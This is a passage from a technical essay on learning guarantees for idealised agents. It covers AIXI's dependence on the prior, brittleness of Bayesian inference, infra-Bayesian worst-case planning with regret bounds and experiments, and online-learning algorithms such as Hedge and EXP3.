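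Suppose action X gives a reward of 1 on every turn and action Y gives 0.1. If ε is small enough, a dogmatic prior built around "always play Y" makes AIXI play Y forever. If Y gave no reward, AIXI would eventually have so little to lose that it would risk trying X. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong. AIXI can imitate it, though random guessing would do better. In a bandit, AIXI can stay with any arm that has a nonzero expected reward.

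This failure can occur without surprising observations. Leike's thesis explains that the agent predicts the results of its own actions well but learns nothing about the actions it avoids. The dogmatic prior also relies on a trap, unlike the Morse-code example. Leike and Hutter note that if the agent's planning horizon grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy converges to optimal behaviour in one class of environments where the agent can always return to any state, so a permanent hell cannot exist.

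We can therefore predict very little about how an agent will act from the universality of its prior. A universal prior gives every computable environment nonzero weight, but for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly the same as that policy in every environment. Leike and Hutter apply this to a proposed measure of intelligence, an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible under another universal prior. If the agent has a fixed, finite lifetime, some universal prior makes all policies equally good by scrambling the agent's actions with random bits before they reach the environment.

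Requiring the universal computer to imitate a standard one with few extra bits would not exclude dogmatic priors. With ε at 0.001, the computer behind the dogmatic prior needs only ten extra bits to run any program for the standard computer. In prediction, ten bits would add at most about ten wrong guesses to the bound. Leike and Hutter consider such computers unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank computers by how easily others can simulate them and found that the calculation has no stable answer. A decade after Leike and Hutter's result, Meulemans and colleagues report that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

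Extra exploration can overcome the prior's bias. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores whenever it expects to gain more information than a gradually falling threshold, and otherwise acts as AIXI would. Its average shortfall from optimal behaviour goes to zero whichever universal prior it uses, provided the true environment is in the class. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous.

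### Similar models, opposite conclusions

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that a good approximation to the perfect prior may not be enough. The paper calls inference brittle if arbitrarily small changes to a model can produce the largest possible changes in its conclusions.

In simple problems, small errors in the assumptions change the answer only slightly. Suppose a bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If someone draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in ten flips, the probability that it is the always-heads coin is about 91%. If the other coins actually land heads 49% of the time, the correct probability is about 93%. Someone who miscounted the coins as 100 and assumed the other 99 were fair would still say about 91%.

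When observations are measured very finely, two nearly identical models can lead to very different Bayesian estimates. In one example, a statistician estimates the mean of an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 after observing a single value near 0.5. The first model has a parameter θ, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Low values of θ put most of the probability near 0, and high values put it near 1. After the observation, this model estimates the mean at 0.5. The second model is identical, except that for every θ below 0.999 it divides the probability density by a billion inside a tiny window around 0.5. Before the observation, the two models give nearly the same probability to every event. If the measurement is precise enough to place the value inside the window, the observation all but eliminates every θ below 0.999, and the second model estimates a mean close to 1. Reducing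 the density for every θ above 0.001 instead gives an estimate close to 0.

The second model fails in the same way as the agent that read the 100-bit message. Almost all its hypotheses give the observation a tiny probability, so the few exceptions receive most of the posterior probability. Owhadi and colleagues proved that this can happen with nearly any standard model, any quantity of interest and any amount of data, as long as the measurements are fine enough. A longer companion paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), shows that more knowledge of the prior need not help. Even if two priors agree exactly on the mean, the variance and any finite number of further moments of the unknown distribution, one can lead to an estimate near 0 and the other to one near 1.

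These results concern repeated independent draws, and Owhadi and colleagues note that Bayesian inference is robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. Small changes to the prior can still have large effects on an agent that sees only one bit per turn, because its hypotheses assign probabilities to entire histories, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ histories of a thousand bits. Suppose two agents have the same prior, except that one also gives the message hypothesis a weight of 10⁻⁶. Before the message, their probabilities for any event differ by at most one in a million. Afterwards, the agent that includes the message hypothesis is practically certain that Y will bring good observations, while the other has no reason to think so.

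One objection is that someone has to tailor these bad priors to the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a standard sensitivity analysis does look for the worst prior given the data, and that the number of ways to go wrong grows with the amount of data. They grant that one could instead measure how often two similar priors would disagree when the data come from a distribution in the model. By that standard, the two agents above would rarely disagree, because both considered the message extremely unlikely. But if the real environment is outside their hypothesis class, the message may be common even though both agents considered it unlikely.

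There is also no simple way to keep the benefits of updating without the risk. In another of their examples, the highest probability that any allowed prior gives to a particular event is 0.5. If every distribution in the model must give the data the same probability, this limit stays at 0.5, but only because nothing can be learned from the data. If the probability each distribution gives the data may differ from a reference value by up to a factor of 2, the limit rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it reaches 0.99. If the difference may be up to 10% on each data point, the limit is above 0.9999 after fifty points.

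Owhadi and colleagues suggest that coarser models might be more robust. An agent that recorded only the share of 1s in each block of a thousand turns could not be misled by a message in Morse code, but it also could not learn from a truthful one.

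## Does planning for the worst case remove failure modes?

A model can also be coarse because it describes some regularities of the world and leaves the rest open. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, learning agents use hypotheses of this kind. The agent prepares for the worst that each hypothesis allows, which gives it some guarantees even in environments that its hypothesis class doesn't explicitly include. These guarantees do not rule out some failure modes, including the one on 010101….

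### Laws and Murphy

An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses are laws. A law gives a set of probability distributions for the next observation, and this set may depend on the agent's action. The real process may use any distribution in the set and may switch between distributions from turn to turn. Kosoy's incomplete models, described earlier, are the equivalent for an agent that only makes forecasts.

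In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy gave the example of a law under which every other bit is 0 and the rest can be anything. A Bayesian who tries to express ignorance about the remaining bits by spreading prior weight over all the distributions that fit this law still has a definite probability for each of those bits, because the weighted average of many distributions is a single distribution. Kosoy adds that an agent can only work with distributions it can compute, so a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the world is no more complex than its own hypotheses.

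To choose a policy, the agent imagines an adversary called Murphy. Murphy knows the agent's entire policy and tries to maximize the agent's lifetime loss, but he must obey the law. Suppose that after action X, the law puts the probability of observation 1 between 17% and 31%, and that after action Y, it requires only that observations 2 and 3 be equally likely. If observation 1 causes a very high loss, the agent should play X, because after Y, Murphy could give observations 2 and 3 a probability of 0 each and show observation 1 every time.

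The sets are convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members. Including the mixtures doesn't change the worst case, because the expected loss under a mixture is an average of the expected losses under its members and can't exceed the highest of them.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which planning for the worst case helps. A character called Omega asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Bob considers both answers to each question equally likely, and he may bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. He assumes that Omega chooses the question independently of the answers, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. An agent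 whose law lets Omega choose the question in any way would find that betting loses money on average in the worst case, so it would decline.

A policy's regret against a law is its expected loss when Murphy does his worst, minus the lowest such loss that any policy could have. Let V be this lowest loss. An environment that obeys the law is one of Murphy's options, so in any such environment,

the policy's expected loss ≤ V + its regret against the law.

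This guarantee covers every environment that obeys a law in the class, including those nobody could describe in full, whereas an ordinary learning guarantee covers only the environments in the class.

Many classes of laws are learnable. Matolcsi shows that for bandit laws, in which Murphy's options depend only on the current action, the gambler's strategy of mostly playing the action with the best average so far still works. Suppose that under the true law, the safest action loses at most c per turn on average, whatever Murphy does. Murphy may mislead the agent by making another action look better for a while. But once that action's average loss rises above c, the agent switches to the safest one, so the agent's long-run average loss never stays above c. Kosoy proved a similar result for laws with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other,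 whatever Murphy does.

### Why the 010101 policy still passes

In the plain X/Y task, the law that lets Murphy show any observations he likes is enough by itself to rule out every lasting failure. Always playing X gives a loss of 0 whatever Murphy does, so V is 0, and the expected share of turns on which the agent plays Y cannot exceed the agent's regret. The policy that plays Y for as long as the observations alternate has a regret of 1 against this law, because Murphy can show it 010101….

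This protection disappears once the observations themselves cause losses. Suppose, as in the Morse-code example, that the agent loses 10 whenever it sees a 1, in addition to losing 1 whenever it plays Y. Its hypotheses are interval laws, each of which keeps the probability of a 1 between two limits on every turn, whatever the agent does.

Murphy can now trigger the mistake only by reducing the agent's total loss. Under the law with limits 0 and 1, he can show 1s forever, which gives the agent an average loss of 10 per turn. To keep the agent playing Y, he would have to show a 0 on every other turn. The agent would then lose an average of only 5 per turn from the observations and 1 from playing Y, for a total of 6. Murphy therefore shows only 1s, and the agent switches to X after the first observation.

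Murphy makes the same decision when the intervals are narrower. If he raises the probability of a 0 by one percentage point, he loses 0.1 immediately and gains only about 0.02 from extra turns on Y. He therefore always does best by making 1s as likely as the law permits, so the agent is in effect watching a coin. Its regret is below 2.2 · (1 − γ), the same bound as for ordinary coins.

The policy therefore learns every interval law and still plays Y forever if the real observations alternate. The alternating environment obeys only the interval law with limits 0 and 1, for which V is 10. The agent's average loss in that environment is 6, which is far better than guaranteed, even though it makes the wrong choice on every turn.

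### What a better law buys

Laws with finitely many hidden states can describe the alternation exactly, so adding them rules out this failure. The square-free sequence is harder because no finite-state machine produces it, but a finite-state law can describe part of it. In Matolcsi's example, the law sets every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 to 0, which fixes one third of the bits, and Murphy chooses the rest.

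Suppose a policy plays Y for as long as the observations follow the square-free sequence. If Murphy shows a 1 at every position he controls, 66.7% of the bits are 1s and the average loss is 6.67. If he shows the square-free sequence instead, only 60.8% are 1s and the loss from observations falls to 6.08, but playing Y adds 1 per turn, for a total of 7.08. Murphy therefore shows the square-free sequence, and the policy has a regret of about 0.41 against this law, however long it runs. Any guarantee of lower regret rules out this policy, whereas a guarantee over ordinary finite-state hypotheses allowed the same failure.

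The guarantee rules out the failure only if the law fixes enough of the 0s. If the law fixed only the bits at multiples of 4, Murphy could make the other 75% 1s. He would then give up 1.42 per turn by producing the square-free sequence, which is more than he would gain from the agent's mistake, so the guarantee would not rule out the failure. More detailed laws give tighter limits. The table shows the limits for a very patient agent with almost no regret against each law, in a world that produces the square-free sequence.

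| Positions the law fixes at 0 | States needed | V | Largest possible share of turns on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| multiples of 4 | 4 | 7.50 | no limit |
| multiples of 4 or 9 | 36 | 6.67 | 59% |
| multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 900 | 6.40 | 32% |
| multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 44,100 | 6.27 | 19% |
| multiples of the squares of all primes up to 17 | about 260 billion | 6.16 | 8% |

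Each percentage comes from subtracting the unavoidable loss of 6.08 from V. Even with the law about multiples of 4 and 9, the agent may play Y on every other turn, because that adds only 0.5 to its loss. The guarantee limits only the total loss, so when unexplained good luck lowers the loss, the agent can make mistakes that raise it back up to the limit.

Worst-case planning has the same limitation in a prediction task. *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* describes an agent that guesses each bit of the square-free sequence, using a law under which every fourth bit is 0 and Murphy controls the rest. Murphy can foresee the agent's guesses and make it fail on every bit he controls, so the agent can guarantee only a quarter of its guesses. An agent with low regret must therefore get at least about a quarter right, which excludes the policy that guesses every bit wrong. But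 it may still guess 1 every time, which makes it right about 61% of the time but wrong on every fourth bit, even though those bits should be the easiest to predict.

Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with this result and would have liked a proof that the agent learns the fourth bits. Kosoy replied that what matters is how well the agent does overall, and that a wrong guess might even make other bits easier to predict. That could be true in some environments, but when guesses don't affect the sequence, the agent gets bits wrong that it could have guessed correctly without doing worse on the others.

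### The hot stove

Matolcsi's main objection uses the example of an agent that has learned from many burns not to touch a hot stove, but knows no laws about anything else. On a rainy day, everything its laws don't cover goes badly, as it expects from Murphy, the adversary it plans against. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to lure it to the stove and keeps its hand away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, so Murphy would not have given up that much to trick it into a burn. None of the agent's laws can explain its luck, and its guarantee no longer prevents it from touching the stove.

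Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair. A law that accounts for most of the good luck restores the protection, as the law about multiples of 4 and 9 did. But it is unclear which laws an agent would need to explain good events in general, or whether they would fit in its memory.

Kosoy replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring. It is testing hypotheses under which touching the stove is sometimes useful, and an agent that never ran such tests could not learn. People who played with chemicals may once have looked just as foolish, yet their experiments led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring. It had already seen the stove burn its hand many times, which would normally be enough to teach it not to touch the stove, and he found it strange that good weather could undo this. He accepted that this might be unavoidable.

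In a further reply, Kosoy agreed that low regret does not by itself keep the agent from touching the stove, but argued that a natural learning algorithm would avoid it. Such an algorithm might repeatedly pick a hypothesis that fits the observations so far and follow the best policy for it. It would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it. This is a reasonable defence of that algorithm, but it relies on details of how the algorithm works that are not part of the regret guarantee.

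Kosoy was also more optimistic about finding a class of hypotheses that is both rich and manageable. A version of Solomonoff's prior with limited computing time would almost work, and the obstacle is computational hardness of the kind expressed by P ≠ NP. Kosoy also took the success of deep learning in many domains as a sign that simple algorithms can use very broad priors.

One proposed solution is a family of laws, one for each of many values of c. Under each law, the stove always burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most c per turn. A run of good luck would fit a law with a low c, so the agent would have no reason to discard what it knows about the stove. Matolcsi argues that there is no good way to define the average. For example, a law could require at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns, but every law of this kind is eventually false in an environment where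 runs of good and bad observations keep getting longer.

The average could instead cover the agent's whole lifetime, but then the law would have to depend on γ, and the class might no longer be learnable. Matolcsi's example is a law under which the stove burns the agent 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and afterwards turns things to gold. The burns take up half of the agent's expected lifespan whatever γ is, which comes to 5,000 burns when γ is 0.9999. If the law specified 10,000 burns for every γ, a sufficiently patient agent could test it in a small fraction of its expected lifespan.

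The false promises in Morse code can also mislead an infra-Bayesian agent. Suppose that some laws require Murphy to send the messages and keep his promises, while no other law with much prior weight requires any messages. When the messages appear, the agent reasons that Murphy would have shown more 1s instead if he were free to. It concludes that he is probably bound by one of the promise-keeping laws, so it obeys the messages and plays Y. Matolcsi suggests that a prior favouring simple laws might prevent this, but a simplicity prior may protect a Bayesian agent too.

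### Small trembles

For a Bayesian agent in an oblivious environment, exact optimality rules out dominated actions as long as the mixture gives every history a positive probability. Exact optimality against Murphy is a weaker guarantee, because Murphy may give pleasant histories a probability of 0, and mistakes after those histories then add nothing to the worst-case loss.

Kosoy illustrates this with a two-step game. In the first step, the agent receives $1 with an unknown probability p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. In the second, it chooses between an action that pays $1 and one that pays nothing. A policy that always chooses the paying action earns 1 + p dollars on average, which is $1 in the worst case, when p is 0. Another policy chooses the paying action only if the agent received nothing in the first step, so it earns exactly $1 whatever p is. Both policies are optimal by the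 worst-case standard, even though the other policy gives up the second dollar whenever the agent receives the first.

Game theorists know this problem from Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose a shop threatens to ruin itself with a price war if a rival opens next door, and the rival stays away. This can be an equilibrium even if the shop would never want to carry out its threat, because it never has to. Theorists rule out such equilibria by assuming that players sometimes make mistakes, called trembles, so that every move has at least a tiny probability. A strategy then has to make sense after every move, and theorists keep only the equilibria that survive as the probability of trembles shrinks to zero.

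Kosoy's "subagent perfect minimax" applies the same idea to Murphy. For a finite set of histories that the law allows, Murphy must give each next observation at least some small probability. We find a policy that is optimal against this restricted Murphy, let the small probabilities go to zero, and then extend the set until it includes every history the law allows. In the two-step game, a tremble means p is at least some small ε. Always taking the second dollar then guarantees 1 + ε, so the wasteful policy, which guarantees only 1, is no longer optimal. Kosoy states that such a policy always exists and is also optimal in the ordinary worst-case sense.

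The definition assumes that observations do not depend on the agent's actions. Under that assumption, it also rules out dominated actions after every history the law allows. Trembles give each of these histories a probability above some positive minimum, so essentially the same argument works as for Bayes-optimal policies. The argument also has the same limitation, because a policy that is only nearly optimal may still play Y after a history that Murphy would rarely allow.

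In the discussion with Matolcsi, Kosoy tried to extend the idea to learning agents. A policy is "robustly optimal" for a law if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when the law includes a little noise. Kosoy proposed requiring the agent to converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law, but soon withdrew the proposal because several laws can be true at once and recommend different policies.

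The counterexample has two observations, p with a loss of 0 and q with a loss of 1, and two actions, a with a loss of 0 and b with a loss of 0.1. Under the law that allows anything, always playing a is the only robustly optimal policy. Another policy plays b after seeing p and plays a otherwise. Without noise, this policy is also optimal, because Murphy never shows p. Showing p instead of q would reduce the loss by 1, and the b that follows would add only 0.1. This second policy is robustly optimal under some narrower laws, such as one where playing b after p makes the next observation another p instead of a q. If the narrower law is true, the broad law is also true, but no single policy is robustly optimal for both.

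Kosoy considered a weaker requirement, that the agent converge to a robustly optimal policy for some narrower version of a true law. But that would permit the policy that sometimes plays b even where b has no benefit. Starting from a law that makes the environment oblivious would rule this policy out, since always playing a is then the only robustly optimal policy for every narrower version. But expressing that law requires hiding information from Murphy, and Kosoy expected that the agent would also have to randomise in a way Murphy could not observe.

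Hiding the agent's random choices from Murphy would make the theory worse at handling predictors, which is another of its uses. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, open box untouched. Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on a version with $10 in the closed box and $1 in the open one. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. This works because the theory lets the environment depend on the agent's whole policy, including its randomisation.

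Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a sufficiently rich prior may never learn that the stove always burns. There could always be some unknown way that touching it helps, so the agent has to keep checking. An agent with a perfect model of its environment would not need to check, but it would also never be pleasantly surprised.

### Regret bounds for laws

Kosoy proved the first non-trivial regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents in *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits*. Appel and Kosoy (2025) developed a general theory in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation, from which it calculates a reward between 0 and 1. An action can be a complete plan for a multi-step episode. Nature may react to everything that has happened so far, as long as it obeys the true laws.

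The agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the best guarantee that any true law in its class makes possible. All the laws in the table above are true of the square-free sequence, and the most detailed one determines the reward the agent must approach or exceed. The theory does not require the agent to do any better than that, so it does not solve the hot-stove problem.

Their algorithm forecasts with a betting market, much like Kosoy's earlier forecaster for incomplete models. Each true law has a bettor who profits from forecasts that conflict with it. With a thousand laws, there is a 99% chance that the forecasts' total conflict with any given true law, measured by squared Hellinger distance, stays below 12.3, however many rounds there are.

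Forecasts can be consistent with a true law and still be too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a slot machine that, according to a true law, pays at least 0.7 on average. It actually pays 0.8, but the forecasts stay at 0.9. The bettor for that law makes no profit because the forecasts never violate it, yet the forecasts could lead the agent to prefer this machine to a better one. The algorithm therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the forecast reward is higher than the reward the agent receives. This limits the total overestimate to roughly the square root of the number of rounds.

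The agent then chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that balance low regret against the chance to learn which laws are false. Appel and Kosoy measure the difficulty of this choice with the decision-estimation coefficient, which they adapt from earlier work on ordinary hypotheses. It describes how much regret the agent may have to accept while its forecasts are still compatible with several laws. If good forecasts are possible and the coefficient falls quickly enough as they improve, the average regret goes to zero as a power of T. If the coefficient falls too slowly, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

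They apply the theory to episodes of H steps in an environment with S visible states and A actions, where Murphy chooses each transition from a set. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret over T episodes is at most on the order of

H · √(S³AT),

while the best earlier bound was on the order of H² · (SAT²)^(1/3). (One factor of H in the difference comes from a new assumption that limits the total reward per episode.) Under the new bound, reducing the average regret to a tenth takes 100 times as many episodes, and under the old one it takes 1,000 times as many. For the linear bandits that Kosoy had studied, the bound now grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square.

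Appel and Kosoy did not try to make the algorithm computationally efficient. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match the square-root rate for episodes.

### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles small problems without memory, such as bandits. The agent averages hypotheses as a Bayesian would when it has reasonable prior weights for them; otherwise, it keeps them as separate possibilities and judges each policy by its worst case among them. When it had only one possibility to consider, it made the same choices as a Bayesian agent in all four test environments.

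The agent needs a special updating rule, because combining Bayes' rule with worst-case planning can make it abandon a good plan. Suppose the first of two bits is a fair coin flip, and the second is either always equal to the first or always opposite to it. The agent has no probabilities for these two hypotheses. After seeing the first bit, it may bet that the second is a 1. A correct bet pays 2.1, a wrong one pays 0, and declining pays 1. Before the agent sees the first bit, the second has a 50% chance of being a 1 under both hypotheses, so always betting pays 1.05 on average under either one. But once the agent has seen the first bit, one hypothesis makes the bet a certain loss. If it updates each hypothesis by Bayes' rule and assumes the worst, it declines whichever bit it saw.

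Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by tracking what the plan would have earned if the first bit had been different. For each option, the agent stores a probability distribution, a scale factor and an offset. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds the expected reward from those histories to the offset. In the example, the option that makes the bet fail now would have made it succeed after the other first bit. Both options therefore still give the plan a value of 1.05, before rescaling, and the agent bets. To keep the calculations manageable, it stores only the extreme points of its set of options, since the worst case always occurs at one of them.

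In one experiment, the agent knew only that the first arm of a bandit paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities could change on every turn. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first arm paid more for a long time, because it plans for the worst case, in which the first arm's probability drops to 0.3 on the next turn. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would make the same choice, so this experiment shows an advantage only over Bayesians with less suitable priors.

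In a second experiment, the agent had to learn which of two arms gave a reward more often. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was which, but left the probability that the world was risky unspecified.

When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs and had a median regret of 9.6. A Bayesian agent that knew the true share of risky worlds got the same results. Another Bayesian agent, which initially believed that only 1% of worlds were risky, suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs and had a median regret of about 610. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its caution led to a median regret of 39.6, equivalent to choosing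 the worse arm 99 times. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior had a median regret of 0.4 and suffered a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs.

These results show that worst-case planning can protect an agent from a bad prior. They are weaker evidence that it protects against missing hypotheses, because every agent's class included both kinds of world. The implementation is also limited to small hypothesis classes. Aryal and colleagues report that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of turns, so its average regret does not go to zero.

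## Can a guarantee hold on every sequence?

The guarantees so far all depend on which observations the agent's hypotheses make likely or its laws allow. Online learning, the study of algorithms that must act while their data are still arriving, offers guarantees that hold on every sequence, without assigning probabilities to the sequences. However, these guarantees compare the agent with a weaker benchmark. No agent can match the best possible guesser on every sequence of bits, but an agent can nearly match the best strategy from a fixed list.

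### The Hedge algorithm

Suppose an agent chooses one of K actions on each of T turns. Every action has a loss between 0 and 1 on each turn, and the agent learns all K losses after it chooses. The losses can follow any pattern, as long as they don't depend on the agent's earlier choices. The agent's hindsight regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single action that did best over all T turns.

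*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) shows how an obvious strategy, playing whichever action has the lowest total loss so far, can go wrong. Suppose one action has losses of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the other has losses of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second turn on, the action in the lead is always the one about to lose 1, so the agent loses 1 every turn, although either action alone would have lost 1 only every other turn.

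The Hedge algorithm chooses at random instead. It plays each action with a probability proportional to

e^(−η · L),

where L is the action's total loss so far and η is a small positive number, the learning rate. If η is √(8 ln K / T), the expected hindsight regret is at most

√(T ln K / 2)

on every sequence of losses. Neuteboom (2020), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, credits this result to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire.

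The proof tracks W, the sum of e^(−η · L) over all the actions. W starts at K. If Hedge's expected loss on a turn is m, that turn multiplies W by at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), a fact known as Hoeffding's lemma. At the end, W is at least e^(−η · L*), where L* is the total loss of the best action, because that action's own term is part of the sum. Combining these facts and taking logarithms gives

Hedge's expected total loss − L* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8,

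and the chosen η makes the right-hand side as small as possible. The proof never asks where the losses came from.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, considers losses that are all fair coin flips. On average, any algorithm then loses T/2 over T rounds, but whichever of the K actions turns out best loses less, by an amount that approaches √(T ln K / 2) as K and T grow.

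### What this means for the X/Y task

With two actions and 10,000 turns, the bound is about 59. Always playing X loses nothing, so an agent that satisfies the bound plays Y at most 59 times on average, whatever it observes. That limit holds for 010101…, the square-free sequence and any sequence designed to fool the agent.

Hedge does better than its bound here. The learning rate is about 0.024, so the probability of playing Y falls from 50% on the first turn to 9% after a hundred turns and below 0.1% after three hundred. The expected number of plays of Y is about 30. The observations don't affect these numbers, because Hedge uses only the losses.

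The policy that plays Y for as long as the observations alternate has a hindsight regret of 10,000 on 010101…, and the version that waits thirty turns before switching to Y has a hindsight regret of 9,970, so neither can satisfy the bound. Both policies passed the earlier test because it weighted the damage by the tiny probability of the pattern under each hypothesis. This bound applies to each sequence separately, so the damage counts in full.

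A policy can stay within the bound and still have a small failure mode, such as playing Y fifty times in a row after a particular pattern. But the bound grows only with the square root of T, so over a million turns it allows at most 589 plays of Y, or about 0.06% of the total.

The agent doesn't need to know T in advance. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives a version of Hedge whose learning rate falls over time and whose hindsight regret is at most √(T ln K) for every T at once. On the discounted scale used for the earlier guarantees, this bound is about 0.007 when γ is 0.9999.

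A guarantee is also possible when the agent sees only the loss of the action it chose. An algorithm called EXP3 runs Hedge on estimated losses. It divides the loss it sees by the probability with which it chose that action, and counts the other actions' losses as 0. The estimates are right on average because the division makes up for the turns on which the agent chose a different action. The textbook proves a bound of √(2KT ln K), which is about 167 for K = 2 actions and T = 10,000 turns.

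### Weak benchmarks

The bound is so effective in the X/Y task because one of the fixed actions is perfect. Suppose instead that the agent must guess each bit of 010101…, losing 1 for each wrong guess. Always guessing 0 is wrong half the time, and so is always guessing 1, so the bound allows 5,059 wrong guesses over 10,000 turns, slightly worse than flipping a coin.

The remedy is to compare the agent with better strategies, which the literature calls experts. Hedge can choose among experts just as it chooses among actions. If the experts are "always 0", "always 1" and the two alternating patterns, the bound allows only 83 wrong guesses on 010101…. A million experts would raise the bound to just 263, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of experts. Adding equally likely hypotheses to a nearly Bayes-optimal agent does much more harm, because its protection under each hypothesis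 weakens in proportion to their number. With Hedge, though, at least one expert has to predict the sequence well. On the square-free sequence, the best of the four is 101010…, which is wrong about 30% of the time, so the agent may make about 3,060 wrong guesses.

An agent can also meet a weak benchmark while playing dominated actions. In the earlier task, a wrong guess loses ½ and a third action, Z, always loses 1. The better fixed guess is wrong on at most half the turns, so it loses at most 2,500 over 10,000 turns. The bound for three actions allows a further loss of 74. On 010101…, an agent could therefore play Z more than 2,500 times and still satisfy the bound, provided it guessed all the other bits correctly.

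Hedge itself would not do this. Z falls behind the better guess by at least ¾ of a unit per turn on average, so on any sequence Hedge plays Z at most about 18 times on average. Limiting internal regret also closes the loophole in the guarantee. Internal regret is the most an agent could have saved by replacing every play of one action with some other action. Replacing Z with a guess saves at least ½ each time, so an agent with internal regret R plays Z at most 2R times. This guarantee against dominated actions doesn't require exact optimality or any hypotheses.

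A fixed benchmark is a poor one when the environment changes. Suppose the agent sees 5,000 zeros and then 5,000 ones. Hedge soon learns to guess 0, but when the ones begin, "always 0" leads "always 1" by 5,000 correct guesses, so Hedge keeps guessing 0 until that lead is nearly gone. It makes about 5,000 wrong guesses, about as many as either fixed guess would make.

Neuteboom describes algorithms with small hindsight regret on every interval of turns, including the second half of this sequence. They start new copies of Hedge at different times, each of which uses only the losses since it started, and a second learner chooses among the copies. Running a copy for every possible starting time would take a lot of computation, but a schedule of intervals that double in length needs only 14 active copies at turn 10,000.

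### When the environment reacts

Hindsight regret measures how another action would have done with the sequence of losses held fixed. If the environment responds to the agent, taking that action would have changed the sequence, so the comparison no longer describes anything that could have happened.

The example of false promises in Morse code shows both sides of this. Y's loss is 1 higher than X's on every turn, and each observation of 1 adds another 10. Once an observation has arrived, it adds the same loss to both actions, so the only difference between the actions in Hedge's calculation is Y's extra loss of 1. Over 10,000 turns, Hedge plays Y about 324 times regardless of what the messages contain, which is far better than repeatedly obeying false promises. The number is higher than 30 because the losses have to be divided by 11 to fit the scale.

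But suppose the first promise is true. An agent that plays Y for the first 1,000 turns loses 1,000 and then gets 1,000 zeros in place of ones, which reduces its loss by 10,000. Hedge misses this reduction because its choices don't depend on any promise, which is also the only reason false promises don't mislead it. Its hindsight regret stays small because the calculation assumes that the ones would have come anyway.

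Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different measure, policy regret. It compares the agent's loss with the loss it would have had by playing the best fixed action from the start, including the effect of that action on the environment. They point out that an algorithm can achieve low hindsight regret without performing well, by finding an action that changes the environment so that every action incurs the same high loss.

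No algorithm can keep policy regret small in every environment. Arora and colleagues describe an environment where every action after the first costs 1 if the first action was y, and 0 otherwise. Over T turns, an agent that starts with y with probability ½ loses about T/2 on average, while one that always plays another action loses nothing. The first agent's hindsight regret is still zero, because all actions cost the same on any given turn. For every possible first action, there is an environment of this kind in which that action makes every later turn cost 1.

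That environment is a trap, and most learning theory excludes traps anyway. Arora and colleagues exclude them by assuming that the losses depend only on the agent's current action and its last m actions. Their method repeats each chosen action for a block of many turns and gives the learning algorithm only the average loss for the block. Actions from before the block stop affecting the losses after m turns, so most of the losses in the block are those the agent would get by always playing the chosen action.

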